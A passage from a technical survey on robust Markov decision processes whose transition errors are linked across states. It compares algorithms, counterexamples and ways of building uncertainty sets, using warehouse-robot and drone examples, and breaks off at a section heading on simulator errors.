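Mannor, Mebel and Xu generalized the budget idea in 2016 with k-rectangular sets, for problems with a fixed number of steps in which a run visits each state at most once. (Here k is not the number of deviations.) Once the transitions out of some states are known, the set of possible transitions out of the remaining states must take one of at most k forms. A rectangular set allows only one form, because knowing the transitions out of some states never narrows the possibilities for the rest. A budget of three deviations allows four, because three, two, one or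 no deviations may remain. The planner includes the current form in the state and solves the larger problem by dynamic programming.

Unlike r-rectangular sets, k-rectangular sets can represent a shared skid rate, provided the planner replaces the range with a finite list. With ten candidate rates, the transitions at the first corner determine those at all the others, so the planner has to track only about ten forms of the set. But the model assumes that the robot learns the exact transition probabilities at each corner after turning there, so it would know the skid rate after a single turn. A real robot sees only whether it skidded, and at rates between 2 and 20 percent, one turn gives very little evidence about which rate is true. The calculated guarantee can therefore be higher than any policy could achieve on the real floor.

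## What can algorithms for linked errors guarantee?

When no Bellman equation fits a linked set, a planner can search the set for the kernel under which a policy does worst, then adjust the policy against that kernel. The accuracy of the policy's stated worst case depends on the search, while the adjustments affect only how good the policy is.

A direct search over the uncertainty set U can overstate the guaranteed return, while the rectangular extension can only understate it, which is safe. The search tries only kernels in U, so the lowest return it finds is never below the true worst case. If it stops too early, the planner reports a guarantee that is too high.

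### Climbing towards the worst kernel

*Policy Gradient Algorithms for Robust MDPs with Non-Rectangular Uncertainty Sets* (Li, Kuhn and Sutter, 2023) describes the kernel by q parameters that range over a convex set. Each transition probability must be a constant plus a weighted sum of the parameters. The warehouse robot's shared skid rate fits this form with q = 1, but a friction value that enters the equations of motion nonlinearly usually doesn't. Li and colleagues minimize costs instead of maximizing rewards, so their adversary looks for the highest expected cost.

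The adversary follows the gradient of the expected cost. Raising P(s, a, s′) slightly changes that cost in proportion to how often the policy takes action a in state s, with later visits discounted, and to how much cost follows a move to s′. The gradient for a shared parameter sums these effects over all the states the parameter influences, so the method keeps the errors in those states linked.

A gradient search can stop at a point that is not the worst case. On the two-bridge route, suppose t lies between 0.2 and 0.7. The chance of success, t(1 − t), is lowest at t = 0.2, where it is 0.16. An adversary that starts at t = 0.6 reduces the chance by raising t, stops at 0.7 and returns a worst case of 0.21.

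To escape such traps, Li and colleagues add random noise to every step and then move to the nearest allowed parameters, a method called projected Langevin dynamics. In the long run, the search visits each parameter value with a density roughly proportional to exp(β × cost). A large β concentrates the visits near the global worst case. On the bridges, the noise can move t back past 0.5.

For a final kernel whose expected cost is within ε of the worst, their theorem asks for a number of steps on the order of

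exp(c × qᵇ) / εᵃ,

where a is above 4, b is above 1 and c is an unspecified positive constant. The cost is exponential in the number of parameters, as one would expect for an NP-hard problem. The guarantee also concerns an average over the noise. To be 95 percent sure about a single run, the planner has to accept an error of 20ε. With one skid rate, the earlier grid of 81 values is more useful, because its error bound has no unknown constants.

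### What the cheaper search certifies

Li and colleagues also give a search without noise, based on the Frank–Wolfe method. It replaces the expected cost by a linear approximation at the current kernel, finds the kernel in U that maximizes the approximation, and moves part of the way there. It stops within 8γ²/(ε²(1 − γ)⁵) steps, but possibly at a trap like t = 0.7. Its cost then falls short of the true worst case by at most

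M × (2ε + N).

N measures how far U is from being s-rectangular. It is how much more the adversary could increase the linear approximation, at most, by choosing from the s-rectangular extension instead of U, so it is zero if U is s-rectangular. M is the largest ratio between how often the policy visits a state under one kernel in the extension and how often it visits that state under another. The theorem assumes that the policy can reach every state from every other state under all of these kernels.

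This bound is weaker than it looks, because the proof limits the gap between the cost under the kernel found and the worst-case cost over the rectangular extension. If a planner adds the error allowance to the cost found, the resulting bound is no tighter than the one from robust value iteration on the extension.

The bridge example illustrates this, although it does not meet the theorem's assumption because the route has no way back. Near t = 0.7, the linear approximation to the chance of success is 0.3 times the first crossing probability plus 0.7 times the second, minus a constant. With the link, the weighted sum is at least 0.42. Without it, the sum can fall to 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.27, so N = 0.42 − 0.27 = 0.15. Since M is at least 1, the bound allows a true chance as low as 0.21 − 0.15 = 0.06, which equals the rectangular worst case of 0.2 × 0.3.

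The noisy search did better than Frank–Wolfe in experiments. Li and colleagues evaluated a policy that moves at random on a grid of 25 cells, with one shared budget for errors in 2,400 transition parameters. On the smaller uncertainty sets, the noisy search found kernels under which the policy performed worse than under those Frank–Wolfe found, so Frank–Wolfe must have got stuck before reaching the worst kernel. On grids of four cells, the difference reached 80 percent. The noisy search took 310 to 430 seconds, while Frank–Wolfe took 500 to 1,950.

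But each noisy run had only 100 steps, and the theorem needs a number of steps exponential in 2,400. Although the runs are good evidence that noise helps, they don't show that either search found the worst kernel.

### One budget shared by all states

Evaluation is much easier if the only link between states is a common limit on the total error. Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular L_p Robust Markov Decision Processes*, study the set of all kernels whose Lp distance from the nominal kernel is at most β. This distance is the p-th root of the sum, over the whole transition table, of the absolute deviations each raised to the power p. Existing NP-hardness proofs do not cover this set because they use sets with many separate constraints.

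Let b(s, a) be the error allowed in state-action pair (s, a). For fixed limits b(s, a), the kernels that satisfy all of them form an sa-rectangular set. The ball is the union of infinitely many such sets, one for each way of dividing the budget β among the pairs. With p = 2 and β = 0.05, for example, one division allows an error of 0.03 in one pair, 0.04 in another and none in the rest, because 0.03² + 0.04² = 0.05².

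For each division, the worst kernel has a simple form. It subtracts b(s, a) × k(s′) from the nominal probability of moving to s′, with the same numbers k(s′) for every state-action pair. The adversary shifts probability in one direction everywhere, from high-value states to low-value ones, and only the size of the shift varies. This makes it possible to write the worst-case return using quantities from the nominal model alone:

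J − max over b and k of [ γ (k·v)(d·b) / (1 + γ k·v_b) ].

J is the nominal return, v is the vector of nominal state values, and d(s, a) is the expected discounted number of times the policy takes action a in state s. The vector v_b gives the values the states would have if b were the reward. A dot denotes the dot product.

The fraction is the penalty for uncertainty, and bisection finds its maximum. For a candidate penalty λ, some b and k do worse exactly when

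γ (k·v)(d·b) − λγ k·v_b > λ.

The left side is linear in k once b is fixed, so the best k has a closed form and we only need to search over b. If some b satisfies the inequality, the true penalty is above λ, and otherwise it is at most λ. Each test halves the interval that contains the true penalty.

For p = 2, each test requires finding the nonnegative vector b of length at most β that a certain matrix stretches the most. Kumar and colleagues approximate the answer from eigenvectors, using on the order of S³A³ log(1/ε) operations in total. If the approximation underestimates the maximum stretch, the penalty is too small and the guarantee is too high.

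This risk is avoidable because kernels with negative entries in b also lie in the L2 ball, so allowing them cannot produce a false worst case. Without the sign condition, the maximum is β times the matrix's largest singular value, which standard routines compute to any desired accuracy in polynomial time. *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs* (Wang and Si, 2026) reports that work by Kumar's group also gives polynomial-time evaluation for the L1 ball.

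In the reported experiments, with up to 128 states and 8 actions, bisection found far larger penalties than random sampling in the same time. A general-purpose local optimizer found slightly larger penalties on average but sometimes got badly stuck. No valid kernel can give a penalty larger than the true one, so the optimizer's higher average suggests that the eigenvector approximation missed the worst kernel in some runs.

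However, the method assumes the ball is small enough that no deviation makes a probability negative, so β can hardly exceed the smallest probability in the nominal model. With 128 possible next states, at least one probability in each row is at most 1/128, so an L2 budget shared by all 1,024 state-action pairs can be no larger than about 0.008. If the nominal model gives any transition zero probability, the budget must be zero. Most physical models rule out some transitions, since a robot can't jump across the warehouse.

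Kumar and colleagues motivate the ball by its volume, which is exponentially smaller than that of the smallest rectangular set around it, but this comparison exaggerates the benefit. When β is small, the ball lowers the return in proportion to the square root of the sum of the squared visit counts d(s, a), while the sa-rectangular set lowers it in proportion to the sum of the counts. The rectangular set's penalty is at most √(SA) times as large, or 32 times for 1,024 pairs. That is still a large reduction, but the ball only limits the total size of the errors and doesn't make errors with a shared cause move together. It allows the skid rate to rise at one corner and fall at the next, as long as the total stays within β.

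### Improving the policy

After a search finds a bad kernel for the current policy, Li and colleagues adjust the action probabilities by a small step that lowers the cost under that kernel, project the result back onto valid probabilities, and search again. They prove that on the order of 1/ε⁴ rounds bring the policy's worst-case cost within ε of the best achievable, provided each search comes close enough to the true worst kernel.

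In an ordinary MDP, steps like these do lead to the best policy. If runs can start in every state, the policy's excess cost is at most a constant times the remaining improvement predicted by the gradient. This property, called gradient dominance, means that the steps can stall only at an optimum.

The worst-case cost over several kernels is harder to handle because it has a kink wherever two kernels tie for the worst cost. At a kink, a set of subgradients replaces the single gradient. The set contains the tied kernels' gradients and all their weighted averages. A policy is stationary if at least one of these subgradients gives no direction of improvement. Wang, Ho and Petrik claimed in 2023 that, for general compact sets, every stationary policy is globally optimal, and others, including Li and colleagues, made similar claims. Kitamura and colleagues showed that this is false even for two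 kernels.

Their counterexample has three states, s₁, s₂ and s₊, and leaving s₊ costs 1. Runs start in s₁ or s₂ with probability 0.45 each and in s₊ with probability 0.1. The discount factor γ is 0.9. Under the first kernel, action a₁ leads to s₁ from both s₁ and s₂. Action a₂ leads from s₁ to s₊ and keeps the system in s₂ if it is already there. From s₊, the system moves to s₂. The second kernel swaps the roles of s₁ and s₂.

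Always playing a₁ costs only the unavoidable 0.1. Always playing a₂ sends some runs through s₊ once more and costs 0.1 + 0.45 × 0.9 = 0.505. Small changes to that second policy make it worse:

| Policy | Cost, first kernel | Cost, second kernel | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| always a₂ | 0.505 | 0.505 | 0.505 |
| a₁ with probability 0.01 in s₁, otherwise a₂ | 0.5046 | 0.577 | 0.577 |
| a₁ with probability 0.01 in s₂, otherwise a₂ | 0.577 | 0.5046 | 0.577 |
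| a₁ with probability 0.01 in both, otherwise a₂ | 0.577 | 0.577 | 0.577 |
| always a₁ | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Under the second kernel, a run that plays a₂ can stay in s₁ at no cost, but an occasional a₁ moves it to s₂, where a₂ leads to the costly state. Under the first kernel, occasionally playing a₁ in s₁ helps a little because it delays reaching s₊. A change that helps under one kernel does much more harm under the other, so always playing a₂ is a strict local minimum. Kitamura and colleagues prove that subgradient descent started there with a small step size η never moves any action probability by more than 3η. Training that starts near the better policy could still succeed, so the example rules out a general guarantee but doesn't show how often training fails.

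Wang and colleagues' proof fails because it requires a nonnegative quantity to be at most a nonpositive one. A 2025 paper by Kitamura and other coauthors assumed that the smallest subgradient must be the gradient of a single kernel. It can instead be an average of several kernels' gradients, as when slopes of −1 and 1, both of size 1, average to 0. An erratum to that paper had already acknowledged the errors in both proofs, though without a counterexample. Li and colleagues' proof makes the same mistake as the 2025 paper. It infers from a small subgradient that some worst kernel has a small gradient, but the theorem it cites gives only an average over worst kernels.

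Li and colleagues had criticized the 2023 proof for assuming that each policy has finitely many worst kernels. The counterexample has only two kernels, so the claim fails even when that assumption holds.

Their outer loop is guaranteed only to reach a nearly stationary policy. Kumar and colleagues' claim that their method finds an ε-optimal policy within ε⁻⁸ iterations also fails, because it takes the number of policy updates from Wang and colleagues. The results on evaluating a fixed policy do not use the refuted step, so a policy stuck at a local minimum can still have a correct guarantee of its own worst case, even if a much better policy exists.

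Li and colleagues' experiments also remain informative about average performance. On a machine-repair problem with 10 states and 25 unknown parameters, they estimated the kernel from 500 observations and tested the resulting policies on the true one. Their policies cost between 6.5 and 8.4, compared with a best possible cost of 5.98, while those from an earlier approximation by Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem cost between 13.4 and 19.3. With 5,000 observations, the two methods' costs were within 7 percent of each other. In an earlier comparison by Wiesemann and colleagues, policies for the s-rectangular extension cost up to 30 percent more than those from the approximation, and policies for the sa-rectangular extension cost up to 60 percent more. All these costs are for one true kernel, so they are little evidence of worst-case performance.

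### When stationary policies are optimal after all

Kitamura and colleagues prove that either of two conditions restores the claim, provided that runs can start in every state.

- Every policy has only one worst transition kernel. Several cost functions may still tie.
- For every policy, one of the tied worst models gives every action in every state a cost at least as high as the others do. An action that improves on the policy under this model then improves on it under all of them.

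The first condition holds when only the costs are uncertain. The second holds for sa-rectangular sets and for the factor models of Goyal and Grand-Clement. Under either condition, subgradient descent finds an ε-optimal policy in a number of steps proportional to 1/ε⁴. The bound also contains a factor of (1 − γ)⁻¹⁸, which is 10¹⁸ at γ = 0.9, so it shows that the method converges but is not a useful estimate of how long that takes.

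A planner can force the first condition on a linked convex set by penalizing the adversary for moving away from the nominal kernel. Kitamura and colleagues point out that a penalty of τ/2 times the squared distance always leaves a single worst kernel if τ is large enough. But the penalty changes the problem being solved. On the original two-bridge route, with t between 0.2 and 0.8 and a nominal value of 0.5, a weak penalty leaves both ends of the range tied as worst. Once τ exceeds ½, the nominal kernel becomes the unique worst one. The penalized worst case is then 0.25, although the route's probability of success is only 0.16 at either end of the range.

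It is an open question whether the claim holds for s-rectangular sets. The best policies for these sets often randomize to balance two kernels that favor different actions, and neither condition holds at such a policy. Kitamura and colleagues found a small s-rectangular example where every stationary policy is optimal anyway, and they conjecture that this holds in general. Dynamic programming already solves these problems, so the answer matters mainly for methods that train policies by gradient steps.

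### Learning the kernel during the run

Wang and Si let the policy learn instead of searching for an optimal stationary policy. The adversary is static, the policy may use its whole history, and the objective is the long-run average reward per step. Regret is the total reward a policy loses compared with the best average reward possible under the true kernel. If expected regret grows more slowly than time, uniformly over all kernels in U, the average loss per step shrinks to zero.

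Such a policy is robust-optimal. Under each kernel in U, it eventually achieves the best average for that kernel, so its worst case is the lowest of these averages over U. No policy can guarantee more, because even a planner who knew the kernel could not beat the best average for it. This holds for a set U of any shape. In Grand-Clément's three-state example with p equal to 0 or 1, a learner averages ½ per step in the long run, while the best stationary policy guarantees ¼.

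The main assumption is weak communication. Under every kernel in U, some policy must be able to get from any state that matters in the long run to any other. Without this assumption, a single mistake can be permanent. For example, if one of two doors leads to a shaft and the kernel determines which, a robot that chooses the wrong door can't recover by learning. Wang and Si construct a similar case in which every policy's regret grows in proportion to time.

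A long-run average also doesn't measure the reward lost along the way. The regret of standard learning algorithms grows on the order of √T over T steps as they keep exploring. Wang and Si therefore propose a policy that divides the run into increasingly long periods. It starts each period with the stationary policy that is best for a candidate worst kernel and runs a statistical test on the observed transitions. If the data contradict that kernel, it switches to a learning algorithm for the rest of the period. False alarms become rarer in later periods. As a result, the policy's cumulative reward is at most a constant below T times the robust average, for any T.

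A pure learning policy achieves the best guarantee without computing it. Computing the guarantee in advance still requires minimizing over U, and the combined policy needs a worst kernel to start from. The results don't extend to discounted returns, where early losses count most.

### Models in continuous time

Many simulators describe motion by differential equations, in which parameters such as mass or friction affect every state. *Policy Gradient for Continuous-Time Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Veeravalli, Bossens and Nitanda, 2026) derives gradients for both the policy and an adversary that controls such parameters. In the main algorithm, the adversary follows its gradient to a nearly worst-case parameter before each policy update. With exact gradients, the error shrinks by a constant factor per update. With gradients estimated from simulated runs, the number of samples needed to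 reach error ε grows roughly as 1/ε². A second algorithm keeps a population of N candidates, and its sample count grows roughly as N²/ε.

These rates are better than the 1/ε⁴ rates above for improving a policy, but they require stronger assumptions. The dynamics and costs must be smooth, successive adversary updates must not change the system's behavior too much, and gradient dominance must hold separately for the policy and for the adversary. Veeravalli and colleagues acknowledge that the last condition may require rectangularity. On a linked set it can fail even with a single shared parameter, as it did for the adversary that got stuck at t = 0.7. Their experiments, on control tasks whose dynamics include a neural network, show a clear advantage over algorithms built for discrete time, but do not test whether the adversary found the global worst case.

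Veeravalli and colleagues also cite a 1/ε⁴ bound for policy gradients on linked average-reward problems, assuming exact gradients. Kitamura and colleagues' example uses discounted costs, so it does not directly refute this bound, but any proof of the bound would have to rule out the same kind of trap.

| Method | Uncertainty set | Guarantee | Cost | Largest instance solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
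| noisy gradient search (Li and colleagues) | convex, probabilities linear in q parameters | worst case of a fixed policy within ε, on average over the noise | exponential in q | 25 states, 4 actions, with too few steps for the guarantee |
| Frank–Wolfe search (Li and colleagues) | convex, all states mutually reachable | error bound no tighter than the rectangular extension | about 1/ε² steps | 25 states if linked, 400 if rectangular |
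| policy gradient with noisy search (Li and colleagues) | as for the noisy search, all states mutually reachable | nearly stationary policy, with the claim of optimality refuted | about 1/ε⁴ searches | 10 states, 25 parameters |
| bisection (Kumar and colleagues) | small L2 ball | worst case of a fixed policy | S³A³ log(1/ε) | 128 states, 8 actions |
| subgradient descent (Kitamura and colleagues) | one worst kernel per policy, or one that is worst for every action | ε-optimal policy | about 1/ε⁴ steps, with a factor (1 − γ)⁻¹⁸ | theory only |
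| learning with a statistical test (Wang and Si) | any, under weak communication | best worst-case long-run average | bounded cumulative loss, given a worst kernel | theory only |
| continuous-time policy gradient (Veeravalli and colleagues) | smooth dynamics with gradient dominance | near-optimal worst-case cost | about 1/ε² samples | control tasks with neural-network dynamics |

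## How should an uncertainty set be built when errors share a cause?

All these algorithms take the uncertainty set as given, and their guarantees apply to the deployed system only if the set contains that system's true kernel. Planners build the set from data and from what they believe about the system. If they believe that several states share a parameter, they can combine the data from those states, which can make the set much smaller. If that belief is wrong, the smaller set may leave out the true kernel.

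### Sampling error and structural bias

A nominal model can be wrong because of sampling error, which shrinks with more data, or because of structural bias in the simulator, which more runs can't correct.

Hoeffding's inequality puts numbers on the sampling error. If an event occurs in some fraction of n independent trials, then with probability at least 1 − δ its true probability is within

√(ln(2/δ) / (2n))

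of that fraction. At 95 percent confidence, δ is 0.05 and the half-width of the interval is 0.136 for 100 trials and 0.0136 for 10,000.

In the warehouse robot example, the tyres skid on 5 percent of turns in the simulator and 15 percent on the real floor. After 100 simulated turns, the interval around 5 percent extends to almost 19 percent, so it includes the real rate, but only by luck. After 10,000 turns, it runs from about 3.6 to 6.4 percent and excludes the real rate, because the extra turns improve only the estimate of the simulator's rate.

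A margin for the simulator's bias has to come from outside the simulator, such as from measurements on the real floor or an engineer's judgement of how far off the friction could be. Counts from the deployed system avoid this bias, and the intervals below assume such counts. But the planner still makes a structural assumption when deciding which transitions share a parameter.

### Covering every state at once

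Suppose a larger warehouse has 100 corners, with 100 recorded turns at each, and the planner computes a separate 95 percent interval for every corner. If each interval misses 5 percent of the time, independently of the others, the probability that all of them hold is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 percent. The product of these intervals is a rectangular uncertainty set that almost certainly excludes the true kernel.

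The usual remedy is the union bound, which limits the probability that at least one of several events happens to the sum of their probabilities. If each interval may fail with probability 0.05/100 = 0.0005, all 100 hold together with probability at least 95 percent. Each half-width grows from 0.136 to 0.204. The half-width grows slowly with the number of intervals because δ appears inside a logarithm, so a million intervals would need a half-width of only 0.296. *Percentile Criterion Optimization in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the same division for Bayesian sa-rectangular sets, where each of the SA state-action pairs gets an error probability of δ/SA.

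The union bound holds however the intervals depend on each other. It is only slightly too cautious when they fail independently, since an exact correction would give 0.203 instead of 0.204, but it is more so when they tend to fail together.

It does not, however, account for dependence among the observations behind a single interval. Turns all recorded on one damp afternoon are not independent trials of the floor's usual skid rate. Hoeffding's inequality then gives an interval for that afternoon, and dividing δ more finely doesn't make the interval valid for other days.

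### Pooling data from states that share a parameter

If the skid rate is the same at every corner, all 10,000 turns are trials of one event. A single 95 percent interval with a half-width of 0.0136 then covers every corner and is one-fifteenth as wide as the separate intervals. A factor of 10 comes from the larger sample and 1.5 from no longer needing the union bound.

This practice is called parameter tying in work on parametric MDPs, whose transition probabilities are functions of a few shared parameters. Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2026) point out in *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* that the planner may pool two transitions only if exactly the same expression gives both probabilities. If an ordinary corner has skid rate θ and a sharp one has 2θ, the planner can't pool them, even though they share a parameter, because their counts estimate different numbers.

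In the machine-repair experiments of Li and colleagues, correct structural knowledge mattered far more than the choice of algorithm. Adding the knowledge that certain transition probabilities were equal reduced the number of unknowns from 25 to five and lowered the cost of their policies after 500 observations from at least 6.5 to 6.02, almost the best possible. The older method they compared against did almost as well, at 6.04 to 6.06.

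Pooling does harm when the parameter is not shared. Suppose 90 of the corners have a skid rate of 5 percent and the other ten, near a leaking machine, have 20 percent. The pooled estimate will be close to 6.5 percent, with an interval from about 5.1 to 7.9 percent. That is a good estimate of the average skid rate, but a robust policy computed from it may send the robot through the leak. More data would only narrow the interval around the same average.

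Checking each corner separately would reveal this leak, because about 20 skids in 100 turns is far more than the 6 or 7 expected from the pooled rate. A corner with a skid rate of 8 percent would probably go unnoticed.

A planner can also allow for some variation between corners. If no corner's rate differs from the average by more than 2 percentage points, adding 0.02 to the pooled half-width gives an interval that covers every corner's rate with 95 percent confidence. The new half-width is 0.034, so the interval is still six times narrower than the separate ones. The 2-point limit is again an assumption about structure, and the planner can't confirm it from the pooled count.

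### Why efficient confidence regions are not rectangular

One can build a single confidence region for the whole kernel instead of treating transitions separately. Li and colleagues describe the standard region, which is based on a kernel's likelihood, the probability it assigns to the observed transitions. The region contains every kernel whose log-likelihood is within a fixed amount of the maximum. Close to the maximum the log-likelihood is roughly quadratic, so the region is roughly an ellipsoid. Using the Cramér–Rao inequality, which limits the precision of unbiased estimators, they argue that no confidence region with the same coverage is smaller once the sample is large.

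The log-likelihood sums contributions from all the observed transitions, so the region places a single bound on the entire kernel. Wang and Si give it as a standard example of a non-rectangular set. Even if the sampling errors in different states are independent, they are very unlikely to all be large at once, and the ellipsoid excludes those combinations.

"Smallest" here refers to volume, though, and a region with less volume does not always give a better guarantee. For 100 independent, normally distributed errors, each with a standard error of 1, the 95 percent ellipsoid is a ball of radius 11.2, while the union bound gives an interval of ±3.5 for each error. The table lists the largest deviation that each region allows.

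| What the return depends on | Ellipsoid | Separate intervals | Rectangular extension of the ellipsoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| one of the errors | 11.2 | 3.5 | 11.2 |
| the sum of all 100 | 112 | 348 | 1,115 |

The ellipsoid is about three times better than the separate intervals when many states matter equally, but about three times worse when a single state determines the outcome. Its rectangular extension is never better than the intervals, so a planner using dynamic programming should build the intervals directly. Wiesemann and colleagues were extending an ellipsoid when they found the sa-rectangular extension so conservative, so part of that conservatism may come from the size of the extension rather than from rectangularity itself.

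All three regions are larger than a single guarantee needs. If the planner knew beforehand that only the sum mattered, ±19.6 would be enough for 95 percent confidence. *Beyond Confidence Regions* (2019) also objects to confidence regions in general on these grounds, because they give a lower bound for all policies at once, while the planner needs one only for the policy it computes. The paper instead proposes a Bayesian set that has to be valid only for the computed value function. This relies on the computed values being independent of the unknown kernel once the data are fixed, which holds in the Bayesian setting.

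### Projecting intervals onto the shared parameters

Pooling can't help when transitions depend on the same parameters through different expressions. Schnitzer and colleagues developed a method for this case. In their leading example, a Mars rover sends messages over two unreliable satellite channels. At each position, a message gets through with probability v₁θ₁ + v₂θ₂, where θ₁ and θ₂ are the channels' unknown reliabilities and the planner knows the coefficients v₁ and v₂ for that position.

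The method has three steps.

1. Count the observed transitions, pool those with identical expressions, and compute a confidence interval from l to u for each distinct expression. The union bound divides δ among the expressions.
2. Keep only the parameter values that satisfy all the intervals, so that l ≤ v₁θ₁ + v₂θ₂ ≤ u at every position.
3. Find a policy that is robust to the kernels these parameter values produce.

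If every interval contains its true value, the true parameters satisfy every constraint in the second step. The resulting parameter region therefore contains them with probability at least 1 − δ, so the projection does not lower the confidence level. The projection can even narrow the range for a transition that nobody has observed.

On the two-bridge route, the chances of crossing are t and 1 − t. Suppose the data give an interval from 0.3 to 0.6 for each. The first interval puts t between 0.3 and 0.6, and the second puts it between 0.4 and 0.7, so t must be between 0.4 and 0.6. With the original intervals, the worst-case chance of completing the trip is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. The projection uses the shared parameter to raise each bridge's lower limit to 0.4, so the worst case becomes 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, even if the adversary may use a different t at each bridge. Requiring the same t at both bridges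 during planning raises it to 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24.

Planning directly with the parameter region is NP-hard in general, so Schnitzer and colleagues replace the set of kernels that the region produces with larger sets that are easier to plan with. Each set in the table contains the one above it, so all of them keep the coverage of the original.

| Uncertainty set | What the adversary may choose | Extra computation |
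|---|---|---|
| kernels from the parameter region | one parameter vector for the whole model | NP-hard in general |
| its sa-rectangular extension | a new vector from the region for each state-action pair | a linear program per pair in every round |
| expression intervals | each probability anywhere between its extremes over the region | two linear programs per expression, once |
| original intervals | each probability anywhere in its own interval | none |

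An option that takes less computation finds only the lowest and highest value of each parameter and lets the parameters vary separately within that box. This discards any link between the parameters. If the data establish only that θ₁ and θ₂ average exactly ½, the box allows each to be anywhere from 0 to 1, so their average can also be anywhere from 0 to 1. The box can therefore be looser than the original intervals.

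The linear programs require expressions that are linear in the parameters. Schnitzer and colleagues therefore replace a product such as z = xy with four linear inequalities, known as McCormick envelopes, which every true value of z satisfies. If x and y range from 0 to 1, the inequalities allow any z from 0 to 0.5 at x = y = 0.5, where the true product is 0.25. If x and y range from 0.4 to 0.6, the inequalities allow only 0.24 to 0.26 at that point. Because narrower ranges give tighter inequalities, the method alternates between tightening the two.

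### How much tighter the sets become

Schnitzer and colleagues tested the sets on data from 100,000 simulated runs per model, at 99.9 percent confidence. They computed the lowest and highest value each set allows for the policy that is optimal in the true model. The baseline already pools identical expressions, so the differences come from projection. These are the results for the largest version of each of four models.

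| Model | Original intervals | Expression intervals | sa-rectangular extension |
|---|---|---|---|
| aircraft avoidance, chance of success | 0.628 to 0.920 | 0.754 to 0.850 | 0.769 to 0.838 |
| Mars rover, chance of success | 0 to 0.877 | 0.599 to 0.635 | no result in two hours |
| betting game, expected final coins | 17.5 to 263 | 56.5 to 65.5 | 56.5 to 65.5 |
| customer engagement, expected cost | 39.1 to 45.4 | 41.3 to 43.8 | 41.3 to 43.8 |

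For the rover, the original intervals could not guarantee any chance of success, while the expression intervals guaranteed a success probability of 0.599 from the same data. Using the expression intervals added only 6 percent to the running time on the rover model, which has 1.7 million states. The parameter box did well on the betting game, which has two parameters, but allowed a cost of up to 687 in the engagement model, whose five parameters are weights that must sum to 1.

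The experiments don't include the worst case over the parameter region itself, so they don't directly measure how much planning with the links would add, but the table gives an upper bound. If the region contains the true parameters, that worst case can't exceed the policy's true value, which is at most the upper end of each range. Keeping the links could therefore raise the guarantee by at most 0.036 for the rover and 0.069 for the aircraft. With this much data, using the shared parameters for estimation and then planning with a rectangular set achieved most of the available gain. With less data, the region would be wider and the links could matter more.

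Schnitzer and colleagues also tried ellipsoids in parameter space, built with a least-squares method that is valid for any sample size. They report that projected intervals were consistently tighter, but their figures show an exception on the largest aircraft model, where expression intervals from the ellipsoid gave 0.768 to 0.844.

All these guarantees assume that the parametric model is correct. The method partly checks this assumption, because the region of parameter values that satisfy all the intervals can turn out to be empty. If the model is correct, this happens with probability at most δ, so an empty region is strong evidence against the model. A non-empty region is much weaker evidence for it. In the warehouse with the leak, a model that assigns the same θ to every corner would pool all the turns before the check, so the check could not detect that the ten greasy corners differ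 from the rest. When the region is empty, Schnitzer and colleagues recommend going back to the original intervals. To be safe, these should be computed without pooling, since pooling relies on the model that now appears wrong.

### Sampling whole environments

So far the true parameters have been unknown but fixed, but they can also vary. A drone, for example, meets different wind every day, and a policy that is robust to the worst imaginable wind may be too cautious to be useful. The scenario approach treats each day's parameters as a random draw from an unknown distribution. It samples whole environments and bounds the policy's violation risk, which is the probability that the policy falls short of a performance threshold in a new environment.

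The simplest version tests a fixed policy in N new environments and takes its lowest performance as the threshold. If the policy would perform below that threshold in more than a fraction ε of all environments, then all N tests must have missed the worst ε of environments, which happens with probability at most (1 − ε)ᴺ. With 300 environments, one can be 99 percent confident that the policy would perform below the threshold in at most 1.5 percent of all environments.

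This bound depends only on N, not on the number of states or parameters or the form of the links between states. Each sampled environment has its own consistent kernel, so no test combines a headwind in one state with a tailwind in the next.

Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2024), in *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments*, extend the argument to environments whose transition probabilities are unknown. They estimate each test environment from observed runs, using intervals and the union bound, and compute a lower bound on the policy's performance in it. A few of these bounds may be wrong, so the theorem allows for some failures and gives a slightly larger risk.

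In their drone example, they trained a policy on 300 environments and tested it on another 300. The certified probability of reaching the target without a crash was 0.71. With 99 percent confidence, at most 2.7 percent of environments give a lower probability, and in 1,000 fresh environments only 0.3 percent did. The planner can certify a higher probability by ignoring the worst test results, but more environments may then fall below it. Ignoring the worst five raised the bound from 2.7 to 5.2 percent, and ignoring ten raised it to 7.5 percent. The theorem places no limit on how badly the policy performs in environments that fall below the certified probability.

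Separate test environments allow any training method. Rickard, Abate and Margellos (2023), in *Learning Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Markov Decision Processes*, instead used the same 200 sampled parameter sets for training and certification. Their risk bound therefore has to account for overfitting, which it does by counting the samples that determine the solution. On a drone model, their policy had a success probability of at least 0.195 in every sample, with a violation risk of at most 24.5 percent. A policy based on independent intervals reached only 0.065, with a risk bound of 100 percent, which is no guarantee. Preserving the dependence between errors took about 24 hours of computation, compared with four minutes for the intervals.

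Rickard and colleagues also ran an older scenario method that computes a new policy for each day's parameters. Its threshold was higher, at 0.301, but it requires knowing those parameters before takeoff. When the drone used a policy computed for a different day, it missed the threshold about 75 percent of the time.

Scenario guarantees require the sampled environments to be independent draws from the deployment distribution. If the samples come from a simulator, the guarantee covers only environments that the simulator can generate. The risk in deployment can still be bounded if the mismatch between the two distributions has a known limit. For example, if no set of conditions is more than ten times as likely in deployment as in the samples, a risk of 2.7 percent could rise to at most 27 percent. If deployment includes conditions that the sampling distribution rules out, such as a floor more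 slippery than any in the simulator, no number of samples can bound the risk.

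## Are real simulator errors systematic?

Linking states through shared parameters helps only if real modelling errors have common causes. Robotics is a good field for checking this, because engineers can send the same commands to a robot and its simulator and compare the motions. The difference at any moment is called the residual.

*The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the reality gap from the performance gap. The reality gap is the difference between simulated and real dynamics and sensors, and the performance gap is the resulting difference in the same policy's return. A policy that reacts to its sensors can correct many small model errors as it goes, so its performance gap may be small even when the reality gap is wide. But even a narrow reality gap can cause a large performance gap if the task depends on what the simulator gets wrong.

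### What would count as evidence

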